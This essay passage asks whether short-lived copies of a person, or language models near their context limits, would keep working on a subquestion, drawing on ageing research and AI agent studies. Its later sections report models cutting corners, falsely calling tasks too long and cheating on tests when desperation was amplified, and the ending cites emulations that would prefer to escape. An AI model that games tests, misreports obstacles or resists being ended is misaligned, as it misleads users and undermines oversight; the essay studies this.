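| April 2020 (254 people) | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 (577 people) | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021, vaccines available (527 people) | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021, vaccines available (490 people) | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age differences were statistically significant in both 2021 surveys but in neither 2020 survey. Older people's answers changed little from May 2020 onwards, while younger people became less likely to choose the relative, as SST predicts.

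The age difference probably shrank during the peak, but the non-significant results don't show that it disappeared. Older people chose the relative more often than younger people in both 2020 surveys. The combined gap was about 8 percentage points, and chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in 20. In 2021 the gap was about 18 points. Jiang and Carstensen don't report a test of whether the gap changed, but a rough calculation from their percentages suggests that chance would produce a change this large about one time in ten.

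The surveys also drew participants from different sources. The first combined users of an online platform with students from one university, and the last used a different platform. Only the May 2020 and March 2021 surveys used the same platform and no other source. Between those two, the share of young adults who chose the relative fell from 65% to 58%, which could easily be chance.

Isolation is a serious rival explanation. In the spring of 2020, many people couldn't visit their families, and the question described the relative as an immediate family member "you have not recently seen". A student who hadn't seen her mother for two months might choose her mother over an author simply because she missed her. If isolation mattered, people who lived alone should have been especially likely to choose the relative at the peak, and they were. Their odds of doing so were roughly twice those of people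 who lived with others, after Jiang and Carstensen adjusted for age and several other differences. In 2021, living alone no longer made a reliable difference.

Jiang and Carstensen also compared people by vaccination status in June 2021. Among fully vaccinated people, 49% of the younger group and 73% of the older group chose the relative. Among the rest, 57% and 65% did, which was not a significant difference. The researchers take this as a sign that vaccines brought the age difference back. But only 142 people in the survey were not fully vaccinated, and people who delay or refuse a vaccine may differ from others in many ways.

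None of the four surveys measured how much time people thought they had left. The virus was far less dangerous to young adults than to the old, so a well-informed 25-year-old had no reason to expect a much shorter life. Young people may still have felt that life was fragile, and also that normal life had stopped, with little chance of meeting an interesting acquaintance again soon.

### Fear of death or a shortage of time

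A diagnosis or an epidemic makes people think about death, so fear may explain their choices better than a shortage of time does. The best-known theory of this kind is terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They built on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who called the fear of death "a mainspring of human activity" (quoted in Grant and Wade-Benzoni, 2009).

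According to terror management theory, people control their fear of death by believing that they are valuable members of a culture that will outlast them. When something reminds them of death, they should therefore defend their culture's worldview, warm to people who share it and judge its critics more harshly. Seeking out family also fits the theory, since relatives offer comfort and usually share one's beliefs.

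Under SST, any ending that makes time feel short should be enough to set off the change, and a longer future should reverse it, whereas under terror management theory people have to be reminded of death. The handover and the imagined lay-off in Gärtner and Hertel's experiment both moved people towards familiar company without threatening anyone's life. The COVID-19 surveys are also hard to explain by reminders of death alone, because every participant in all four surveys first read that the disease could kill. These results favour SST only modestly, because the handover and the lay-off could have caused fears of their own.

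A finding that supports terror management theory has also failed to replicate. In a 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about either their own death or something else, then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticized it. The students who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the author who praised the country. Klein and colleagues tried to repeat this in *Many Labs 4* (2022), with more than 2,000 participants at 21 laboratories. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others designed their own version, but the effect appeared in neither group.

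Supporters of the theory objected that the analysis should have excluded the laboratories that had tested too few people. The failure also concerns only one of the theory's many experiments. But that experiment was a classic, and if a brief reminder of death has a large effect on how people defend their culture, the effect should have shown up with this many participants.

This failure doesn't rule out a simpler explanation based on fear, because frightened people may want their families even if they have no urge to defend their culture. Sullivan-Singh and colleagues describe a finding from the SARS survey that fits this explanation. Younger adults who chose the close partner at the height of the epidemic recovered from their distress more slowly than other younger adults, even after the researchers controlled for initial distress. If choosing family were simply a healthy adjustment to a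 short horizon, they should have recovered at least as quickly.

If fear, rather than short time itself, changes people's priorities, a copy that felt calm about its ending might carry on much as the original person would, and a designer could try to choose people who would stay calm. If short time is enough on its own, staying calm wouldn't prevent the change. We can't tell which is true from the public events, because they brought fear and a sense of ending together.

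Fear of death and calm thought about it may also affect work differently. Grant and Wade-Benzoni, who study organizations, distinguish anxiety about death from reflection on it. They write that after September 11, some employees suffered crippling anxiety that led to stress and absence from work, while others thought about the meaning of life and made remarkable efforts to help other people and society. They propose that anxiety makes people protect themselves and withdraw, while reflection makes them want to contribute. Their theory rests on scattered evidence, but it is a better guide to engagement than people's choices between spending time with a relative and spending it with an author.

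### Working for people who come after

A legacy motive is a wish to leave behind something that will matter to others. It gives people a reason to work on things they won't live to see, which comfort and enjoyment don't easily provide. Pachana and Baumeister (2021), in *Better Later Than Never*, observe that most purposes connect what a person does now to a future event. When people have less time left, they can turn to goals they will reach soon, or they can accept that they are working towards something they will never see. Pachana and Baumeister add that people begin to care about how others will remember them, though they gain nothing from it after they die.

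Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues tested how a reminder of death affects giving in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012). People usually give less to those who will benefit in the future than to those who will benefit now. After a reminder of death, participants gave more to future recipients than to present ones. The researchers conclude that thinking about death makes people want to have a lasting effect on others.

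This is nearly the opposite of the simple prediction that people with little time care only about the present. It also fits Brandtstädter's view that people with a shrinking future turn to values beyond their own lives. But like terror management research, these experiments relied on brief reminders of death, so they also need large replications. Participants made a single decision about money, which takes much less persistence than an hour of reasoning.

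Whether people keep making an effort for others may depend on how those others respond. Pachana and Baumeister cite research by Sheung-Tak Cheng suggesting that older people's concern for the next generation may last only if they feel that younger people respect and appreciate what they do. For example, an old carpenter may eventually stop giving advice if his apprentices ignore it.

Nobody will remember a copy separately from Hugh, and its proof will carry no name, so a wish for fame would give it little reason to work. It would get no thanks either, because it will be gone by the time another copy reads the proof. But it would know that the reader is another version of Hugh, and could judge fairly well whether he would value a careful answer.

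## Endings that are minutes or hours away

Barber's participants imagined having six months to live, more than 4,000 times as long as a copy's hour. Only a few studies concern endings that are minutes or hours away, and most of them were not tests of SST. Their subjects were prisoners in Texas just before execution, people in Hawaii who thought a missile was about to hit them, players of an online game on its last day, and students eating chocolate.

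People near an ending may behave differently because they are afraid, because they no longer expect to benefit later, or because they want to spend the time on something that matters to them. Only fear would be likely to disrupt a copy's work regardless of why the copy was doing it.

### Last statements before execution

Texas lets prisoners make a statement minutes before it executes them, and publishes the transcripts. *Positive Emotional Language in the Final Words Spoken Directly Before Execution* (Hirschmüller and Egloff, 2016) analysed the statements of 407 people executed there between December 1982 and June 2015. A program checked each word against lists, counting "love" as a positive emotion word, for example, and "hate" as a negative one.

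In the average statement, 9.6% of the words expressed positive emotion and 2.7% expressed negative emotion. The usual figures for speech are 3.4% and 1.5%, so the prisoners used more of both, especially positive words. Some spoke to their victims' relatives as well as their own, and one hoped the execution would bring "closure or some type of peace".

Hirschmüller and Egloff see the positive words mainly as a defence against the fear of death, in line with terror management theory. They also think the lack of time may have turned prisoners towards the present and the people close to them, as SST predicts. Statements with more positive words contained more present-tense verbs and more words about other people. But "I love you" contains both a positive word and a word about someone else, so the link between positive words and words about other people may mostly reflect how often prisoners said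 that phrase.

The more positive statements also contained fewer words such as "think" and "because", which people use when they are working something out. Emotion may crowd out reasoning near the end, but the pattern could also arise because someone saying goodbye has nothing to work out, or because each use of a word like "love" in a short statement lowers the percentage of other words.

A last statement is a poor test of priorities, because a prisoner strapped to a gurney can only speak or stay silent. Of the 527 people Texas executed in this period, 108 declined to speak. The prisoners had also spent an average of 11 years on death row, so many could have prepared their words long before. And the transcripts leave out some profanity, which makes the statements look gentler than they were.

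*Dying is Unexpectedly Positive* (Goranson, 2018) compared 396 last statements from the same Texas records with those of 117 people who imagined that they would be executed the next day. It also analysed 188 poems by death-row prisoners, most of whom presumably had longer to live when they wrote them.

| Average share of words | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Real last statements | 9.2% | 2.6% |
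| Poems by death-row prisoners | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Imagined last statements | 6.4% | 7.0% |

People who imagined their execution used far more negative words than people who were actually facing execution. If imagining an ending causes more dread than facing one, experiments in which students write about dying in six months have a problem. Kennedy and Mather suspected that their students might mainly have felt dread, and the execution finding makes that more plausible.

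The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Goranson had asked the people imagining execution to try to feel the emotions they would have when facing it. When 151 other people read a mixture of real and imagined statements, they could not tell which were which. Online readers and trained raters both rated the real statements as more positive than the imagined ones, but only the online readers rated them as less negative.

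The poems contained about as many positive words as the last statements, which makes it less likely that having only minutes left caused the positive language. Prisoners on death row may use such language whenever they write or say something short and emotional. The last statements contained fewer negative words than the poems, but that could be because a poem isn't a farewell, or because prisoners who write poetry differ from the rest.

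Goranson also studied the blogs of 25 people who died of cancer or of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Their use of positive words increased as death approached, while their use of negative words did not clearly change. Because Goranson followed the same people over time, this is better evidence of a change than a comparison between groups would be. But the blogs cover months rather than hours. On average, the patients began them more than a year before they died.

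The posts did not get reliably shorter as death approached. This is some evidence that dying people can keep up a piece of work, but Goranson selected only blogs that had at least ten posts over at least three months and whose authors were still writing them when they died, which leaves out people who gave up early. The patients had also chosen to write, and they were writing about their own lives.

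### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday, January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message told people to take shelter and said it was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels.

In a later survey, 28% of respondents said they had believed the warning at first, 45% had been unsure and 27% had not believed it. Those who believed it had reason to think they might die very soon, since a real missile would have struck within 12 to 15 minutes, according to *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018). Gissing and Avci collected media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning and counted the actions they reported.

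| What people said they did | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Checked social media | 26 |
| Searched websites | 16 |
| Listened for sirens | 16 |
| Contacted others to check the warning | 15 |
| Watched television for news | 11 |
| Called the authorities | 3 |
| Called or texted to warn others | 23 |
| Called or texted to express their feelings | 22 |
| Gathered family members | 16 |
| Sought shelter in the building they were in | 43 |

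One person could mention several of these. In total there are 87 reports of checking whether the warning was true, compared with 38 of gathering family or getting in touch to express feelings, but about 64 people may not have checked at all. The counts also depend on what journalists asked and which answers they printed.

DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed residents for *Death was not in the agenda for the day*. Most respondents looked for more information instead of taking shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. But the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so the sample probably overrepresents people who check social media in a crisis.

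Seeking information and contacting family overlap. Harlow's *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert* reports that many people checked with family and friends whether the alert was real. A man who rang his sister might have wanted to ask what she had heard, warn her and tell her he loved her. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) found a similar mixture in 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes. People tried to make sense of the warning, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. The researchers did not report how common each response was.

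People who kept checking needed the information within minutes, to decide whether to hide in the bathroom or go back to bed, so a short horizon gave them no reason to do without it. Their checking may look like a knowledge goal, but it doesn't conflict with SST's prediction that people drop such goals when time is short.

Calls to express feelings fit SST better, though only about one person in ten mentioned making one. That low share is weak evidence against the theory, because on a Saturday morning many people were already at home or in a hotel with their families and had no need to call them.

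People mentioned fear more often than any other feeling. Fifty-one said they had been fearful, 21 that they had panicked, and 13 that they had been calm. Many people stayed anxious for days after the correction, according to the University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*. People with cancer and prisoners on death row usually have months or years to get used to the idea of dying, but the people in Hawaii did not, and neither would a copy that suddenly discovered what it was.

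But the uncertainty gave people in Hawaii a reason to check whether the missile was real and to look for shelter that might save them. A copy can't postpone a fixed ending, so it has less reason to stop working. Sixteen of the 207 people took no action, including seven who thought that nothing could be done. Those seven were the closest to a copy's position, but Gissing and Avci do not report how they spent the time, or whether any of the ten people who were at work when the alert came kept working.

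Some people froze because they had no plan. Lisa Foxen, a mother of two in Honolulu, knew what to do in a hurricane or an earthquake, but a missile was new to her and she felt "almost like a deer in headlights" (MPR News, *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency*, 2018). Unlike her, a short-lived copy would have a definite task.

### The last day of an online world

In December 2011, XLGames opened its online role-playing game ArcheAge to a limited number of Korean players for an 11-week test. When the test ended, the company would delete all the players' characters, money and houses. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analysed the records of all 81,174 players. Their title refers to a saying often attributed to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would end tomorrow.

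Kang and colleagues compared what each player did on their last day with what the same player had done before. They called an action unusually frequent if the player's count for that day was more than two standard deviations above their own average, and unusually rare if it was more than two below. For a player who averages ten quests a day with a standard deviation of three, more than 16 quests would be unusually frequent and fewer than four unusually rare. They left out players who had logged in on fewer than five days, which left 22,945 players.

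About 41% of these players did at least one thing unusually often or unusually rarely on their last day. The researchers tracked 75 kinds of action, so some of these cases would occur by chance, but the changes formed a pattern. Players who stayed until the end tended to cut back on gaining levels, changing their characters' abilities, and accepting and completing quests, and to send and receive more mail, exchange more items and form more parties (small groups that play together).

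Kang and colleagues explain that players usually do quests and gain levels for what they can do later, rather than for fun. A stronger character is useless if the company is about to delete it. Fear is an unlikely explanation, because nobody was in danger.

Players who quit before the end of the test also did fewer quests, gained fewer levels, sent more mail and exchanged more items on their last day. So these changes don't require the whole world to end, and may happen whenever someone is about to stop playing. But the early quitters were more likely than those who stayed to kill other players' characters and delete their own, and less likely to form parties more often than before.

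The drop in levelling may have a more mundane explanation. In most games of this kind, each level takes longer to reach than the one before, so players gain levels more slowly in the eleventh week than in the first, whether or not the game is about to end. Kang and colleagues compared the last day with an average of all earlier days, which would not separate this slowdown from an effect of the ending. They also rank the actions without reporting how far each one fell, so it is hard to tell whether players nearly abandoned quests or just did somewhat fewer of them.

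The extra mail and parties could reflect the shift towards meaningful goals that SST predicts, with players saying goodbye to friends they had made over 11 weeks. But players may also have been giving away items that were about to disappear, or teaming up for a difficult quest they had always wanted to try. Public chat became neither happier nor sadder overall on the last day, but the researchers could not see private channels, where goodbyes were perhaps more likely.

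Behaviour didn't collapse across the game, either. Only 334 players murdered a character of their own race in the last two weeks, although the usual penalties would soon mean nothing. Kang and colleagues had also expected players to spend their money faster as the end approached, but players spent a slightly higher share of it in the ninth week than in the last. The researchers suggest that players bought things earlier because it takes time to enjoy them.

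Players who stopped doing quests still logged in on the last day, so they had not lost interest in the game. They had dropped only the part that was mostly preparation. A copy might likewise stop working on proofs if it had always seen them as a chore that would help its career. But a copy's proof survives and someone uses it, whereas the company deleted everything the players had earned.

Reporting bugs resembled a copy's work more closely. Companies run tests like this partly so that players will find bugs, and a bug report is useful to the company after the test world has gone. If players had kept reporting bugs up to the last hour, that would be encouraging for HCH. Kang and colleagues' records cover only what players did inside the game, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

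### The last chocolate

Even a trivial ending can matter. The University of Michigan's *Experiences are better when we know they're about to end* describes an experiment that the psychologists Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth published in 2012. Fifty-two students tasted five kinds of chocolate without knowing in advance how many there would be. The researchers drew the chocolates in random order from a hidden pocket in a bag, according to The Atlantic's *Why That Last Piece of Chocolate Tastes the Best*. They told some students that the fifth was the last.

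New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that 64% of the students who knew the fifth chocolate was the last chose it as their favourite, compared with about 22% of those who didn't know. If position made no difference, each of the five chocolates would be the favourite about 20% of the time.

Better memory for last things, a common explanation of why people like them, can't account for this result, since the fifth chocolate was equally fresh in both groups' memories. O'Brien suggests that people want "to get something good out of this while I still can" (The Telegraph, *Why the last chocolate tastes the best*), or that they have learned to expect happy endings. Calling a chocolate the last one may also have made it stand out.

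This experiment separates the motives better than the studies of real danger do. The students had nothing to fear and, since a chocolate offers only immediate pleasure, no investment in the future to give up. Knowing about the ending seems to have made them enjoy the chocolate more, which the arithmetic of exploration doesn't predict, so the experiment gives some support to the stronger reading of SST. But it was one experiment with 52 students, and enjoying a chocolate more is very different from finding it meaningful.

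A copy that likes mathematics might similarly enjoy its last problem more than usual, which should help it keep going. But if people overrate a chocolate because it is the last, a copy might also overrate the only proof it will ever write and check it less carefully. This is a guess, since the students were judging a taste, not looking for errors.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies measured how well people worked on an abstract problem as the end approached. The prisoners had no task. The people in Hawaii had an emergency to deal with, the players could do whatever they liked, and the students only had to eat.

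A copy would have ordinary work to do and no life afterwards, and these studies cover those two conditions only separately. The prisoners faced a final ending but had nothing to work on, while the players and students were doing ordinary things with the rest of their lives ahead of them. Researchers also cannot assume that an effect found at two months, as in Hong Kong before the handover, keeps getting stronger as the time shrinks to an hour. The usual scale for future time perspective would not help them find out, because someone with an hour left and someone with a month left could both firmly reject the statement "Many opportunities await me in the future" and so get much the same score.

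Researchers could still get closer to an answer with a version of the chocolate experiment. They could ask people to look for errors in a series of short proofs, tell half of them that the fifth proof was the last, and compare how long each group spent on it and how many errors they found. They could also vary whether someone else was waiting for the result. This would show whether an ending affects careful work when fear plays no part, and whether concern for the next person makes up for having no later use for the answer.

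Participants in such an experiment would still face the end of a session, not the end of their lives, and would go home afterward, as Hugh did after his 15 minutes. Researchers can't ethically make someone believe they have an hour to live.

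## People and language models given short pieces of a larger problem

Ought gave volunteers ten minutes to work on a problem that someone else would have to finish. Software developers now do much the same with language models such as Claude. Ought's volunteers went home after their turn, so their experience mainly shows whether people can do useful work in short stints. A language model's run does end soon after it answers, but its developers did not build it to imitate a particular person such as Hugh.

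### Ten minutes each

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a relay that Ought ran from September to November 2018. The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of problems that require mathematical insight and code. After ten minutes, the player passed their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The chain ended when a player found the right answer. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical puzzle.

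The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or about seven turns per puzzle, and each new player had to catch up before making progress. Many puzzles therefore got too little time for the low success rate to mean much. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and they suggest that players might improve with practice.

The longest chain had 41 players, and it probably failed because of one wrong line of code. The mistake remained until the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes. A copy checking a long proof could have the same trouble, however motivated it was.

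One player commented under the post that the time limit and the handovers had put them under a lot of pressure, and that they spent a few turns only reading. They might open a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a definite job they could do without understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Lemma Aa is also a definite job that can be done without understanding the whole problem.

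This is one person's recollection from well over a year later, but the complaint was about pressure and confusion, not boredom. Players who got bored could stop volunteering, and most players worked on only a few puzzles.

### Judging one step of an argument

Everyone in the relay could see the whole puzzle, but a copy in HCH may see only its own subquestion. Mosaic, a web app that Ought (2018) built for splitting questions into smaller ones, came closer to HCH in this respect. According to Stuhlmüller, one of Ought's founders, the early participants knew the research background. This gave them a reason to care about a dull subquestion, which a stranger would not have but a copy of Hugh might.

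During 2019, Ought switched from having people break down problems to having them judge an expert's work piece by piece. In an experiment that Ought (2020) reported in January, each participant judged one step of an argument for a true or false claim about a film review. With no supporting steps to judge, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better with one or two levels of steps.

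However, participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid. In its summary, Ought called the method "brittle", even for arguments of one to five steps. Copies of one mathematician checking a proof should disagree less, since they would share standards and a proof has stricter rules than an argument about a film. The main results measure accuracy and disagreement, so they are weak evidence about how hard people tried.

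Ought appears to have published no later experiment of this kind with people. By April 2022, it had moved on to factored cognition with language models. In a post from that month, listed in *Ought*, an index of posts about the group, its founders discuss supervising how AI systems reach their answers.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the end of its window

Programmers who use language models have built something like Ought's relay. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In an engineering post, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a set-up for projects too long for one window. One AI agent (a model that can take actions such as running code) split the project into tasks. Another worked on one feature at a time and left notes so that a new session could continue.

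Anthropic used fresh sessions partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported this in September 2025 and called it "context anxiety". Its researchers found that the model summarized its work and made quicker decisions when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window (Nolan 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished with plenty of room to spare. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its estimates were very precise despite being wrong.

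Cognition solved the problem by enabling a million-token context window but letting the model use only 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally. So its behavior depended on how much room it appeared to have, much as people's goals in SST depend on how much time they think they have left.

Anthropic saw the same behavior in Sonnet 4.5. Summarizing earlier work to free up space didn't stop it, but starting a fresh session with good notes did. Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed that behavior on its own". For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's documentation recommends telling the model if its work will be saved or its context summarized, because otherwise it may try to wrap up as it nears the context limit.

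Other models also give up, supposedly for lack of room. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with versions requiring up to 4,095 moves. Every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, but 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures included a statement that the task was too long or complex to complete, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

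Attempts with such complaints were about 15 percentage points less accurate, after the researchers controlled for model and puzzle size. But correct answers with complaints were 54% longer than those without, so a complaint did not necessarily mean less effort. Igbinedion and colleagues think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. But they asked for the estimates only after each attempt, so a bad estimate could equally result from struggling.

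Training can reduce these complaints. The researchers trained a smaller model on correct solutions without complaints, then tested it on puzzle sizes left out of the training. On five-disk puzzles, the share of attempts with complaints fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 77% to 83%.

### Newer models with a limit in view

Some newer models still finish early. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions about American federal finances and warned them when their context window was nearly full. The models could summarize old material to make room and keep working. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually acknowledged the warning and gave its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly made room and continued.

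Opus 5.5 may have been unfamiliar with the tool, since it edited its context in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42–53% for the others. Training may also explain some of the early summarizing. Unless instructed to wait, Kimi K3 typically started summarizing when its 128,000-token window was only 29% full, and Devoto and colleagues point out that its developers penalized overly long runs during training.

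In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks, each with three requested working times, and asked them to work for the full period. With the shortest request for each task, Claude Fable 5.1 exceeded the requested time in 79% of runs, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. With the longest, it stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after less than a third of the period. It mostly worked for as long as the task needed. GPT-6 Astra finished 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time.

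A language model that is shown how little time it has left may settle for less while putting in about as much effort. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer within four to six minutes. They reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when both agents were told only the total time, and in 32% when both were also shown the seconds remaining at each turn. With the countdown, they accepted offers much more readily, but they wrote about as many words in total and did about as much reasoning per message.

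Agents can also persist too long. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found that five leading models were too optimistic about their budgets and kept working on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Cognition, which first reported early finishing in Sonnet 4.5, now trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. That is a customer story on the model maker's own site, but it fits the view that early finishing depends on the model and its training and doesn't happen in every short-lived system.

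### Hurrying or a change of goals

A student who writes faster in the last five minutes of an exam still cares about the exam. Similarly, a model near its limit has good reason to save enough room to write down its answer. It is rationing the room it has left to reach the same goal, whereas SST describes a change of goals.

*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 rationed its tokens when told that few remained. With a secret limit of 250 tokens, the model ran out mid-answer 82% of the time. When told it had about 500 tokens left, although it had far more, it planned about a third less before writing code and still got every task right. The experiment had only ten runs per task, and a program checked the answers by looking for expected patterns.

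Because models learn from human writing, they may also imitate people with deadlines. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a pattern of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to desperation. The pattern became active during a long coding session when the model noted how fast it was using its tokens. When researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, the model cheated more often on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly.

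Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) stress in the full paper that such patterns don't imply that the model feels anything. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that simple averages of word meanings reproduced much of the evidence that the patterns represent emotions, rather than words often found near mentions of those emotions. This is a reason to be cautious about what the patterns represent, but it doesn't account for the cheating, which changed when the researchers changed the pattern.

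The model stayed on its task even with the desperation pattern active. The Transmitter quotes it as reasoning, "I need to be efficient," before it resolved to continue. Cheating to pass a test is bad work, but it is still an attempt to finish the assignment. A copy that behaved this way might return a flawed proof of lemma Aa, which is a different problem from a copy that would rather think about its daughter than work on the proof.

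A model that had really shifted its goals would behave like that second copy. It would have to leave its task for personal or emotional subjects, or prefer a warm conversation to an equally short piece of reasoning, and do so more often when its run was about to end for good. Personal or reflective text alone would not be enough evidence, because *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents with no task drifted into philosophical text about themselves.

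Researchers would also have to separate the effect of having few tokens from the effect of being near the end of a run. Suppose a proof takes 5,000 tokens. They could give one model 6,000 tokens and another 50,000, and tell both that their run ends for good after this task. A third model would also get 50,000 tokens but would be told that it will go on to other work.

| What the model knows | If it is only rationing | If a near ending changes its goals |
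|---|---|---|
| Barely enough room, final task | It hurries | It hurries or leaves the proof |
| Ample room, final task | It works normally | It may leave the proof |
| Ample room, more work to follow | It works normally | It works normally |

Only the middle row distinguishes the two explanations. Cognition's larger window can't distinguish them, because it both gave the model more room and made the end seem further away.

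The closest evidence comes from agents that had time to spare. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which GPT-6 Astra finished tool-use tasks on time. In 11 of them the agent was still making progress near the end, in 24 it rechecked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. These groups cover all 49 runs, so the researchers evidently didn't need a category for agents that switched to other subjects. But they weren't looking for a change of goals, and the instructions they gave the agents didn't mention that anything would end for good.

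## Would a short-lived copy stay with its subquestion?

SST gives a reason to worry about Hugh's copies only if four things are true:

1. The copy believes that it will soon end.
2. People who believe this put emotional meaning ahead of learning.
3. Working on an abstract subquestion counts as learning.
4. The change in goals is fast enough and strong enough to spoil the answer.

A copy could also abandon lemma Aa because the lemma is boring, but Hugh might do that too, with decades ahead of him.

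The claim about people has the most evidence, including the imagined lay-off and the Hong Kong handover. But those findings are averages, and the goals of the women with metastatic cancer showed that people can put meaning first without losing interest in learning. The rest of the argument is about copies, and nobody has one to study.

### What the copy expects to happen to it

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular people's brains that keep those people's memories and mental habits. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start with the workday and end or retire by the time it is over. Many of their tasks take about an hour as the spur experiences it. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the em that continues learns nothing from their work.

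Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he compares a spur to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party and won't remember the party the next day. Towards the end of the evening, she could tell herself that she is about to die, because tomorrow's person won't remember any of this, or that she will go on tomorrow and will simply have forgotten. A spur could take either view, but Hanson predicts the calmer one, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along".

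This prediction depends on competition. Ems in Hanson's scenario earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, and most of the wages go to copies of about a thousand unusually productive people. If one person's copies spend their hour grieving and another's spend it working, employers will copy the second person. So Hanson is describing the people left after harsh selection. Hugh's designers may have chosen him for his good judgement without asking how he feels about being a copy.

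The comparison with a party is also a little too comforting, because the woman who forgets the party still has the body that danced and may feel the effects the next day. The only thing that carries over from the spur's hour is the work it handed in.

Philosophers disagree even about an easier case, a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller out of new matter. In a survey of 931 philosophers reported in the blog post *Who Are You?*, 36.1% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, 31.1% that the traveller dies, and 32.6% gave some other answer. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that this question is only about a person's successors. Hugh is more like a spur's sibling, since they share a past up to the moment of copying and nobody carries on from the end of the spur's hour. A copy that thinks it is about to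 die may therefore be right.

Habit might keep it calm for a while. In his talk, Hanson describes an em plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself every day. Each does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. After 20 years, he remembers a life of short workdays and free afternoons. Every new copy remembers the same thing, because the copies that ended passed on no memories. Copies of Hugh would likewise remember always going home after work. But a copy that can prove lemmas can also work out that these memories are no evidence of whether he will go home today.

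### A copy that bargains

In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Holden Karnofsky imagines how such a copy might react. A man with a deadline asks a company to make a temporary copy of him, and only half listens to the explanation. The copy wakes up in a hotel room, joins a video call and sees himself on the screen. The man on the screen is the original, who asks him to write the first half of the report.

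The copy objects that he wanted to make a copy, not be one. He asks, "And then what? I die?" Reading from the company's notes, the original says no: the copy will work hard today, have dinner with his favorite people and go to sleep, and tomorrow his life will go on without the memory of this day. The original asks how that differs from an ordinary night's sleep. If the copy refuses, he will spend the day in the hotel and miss the dinner. He will still go to sleep with the same result, but they will have missed the deadline.

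Karnofsky thinks some people would go ahead at this point. If someone still refuses, the company can offer to let the copy do the work and then retire to a community of people who run very slowly. Or the copy can stay at normal speed as something like the original's twin, though neither of them would be allowed to make a temporary copy again.

This is a short, casual sketch meant to make the idea easier to picture, so it isn't evidence of what people would do. But it shows how much of a copy's time could go on negotiation. Karnofsky's copy has a whole day, so half an hour of argument takes up little of it, but a copy with only an hour would lose half its working time. Karnofsky's copy also has an emotionally meaningful dinner to look forward to within its lifetime, which the company can make depend on the work, whereas Hugh's copies would have no such evening.

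Some people might agree to end even if they see it as death. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A copy of Hugh can count on this, because Hugh will still be there to bring up his daughter. Shulman expects that emulations that care mainly about their own survival "would prefer to escape".

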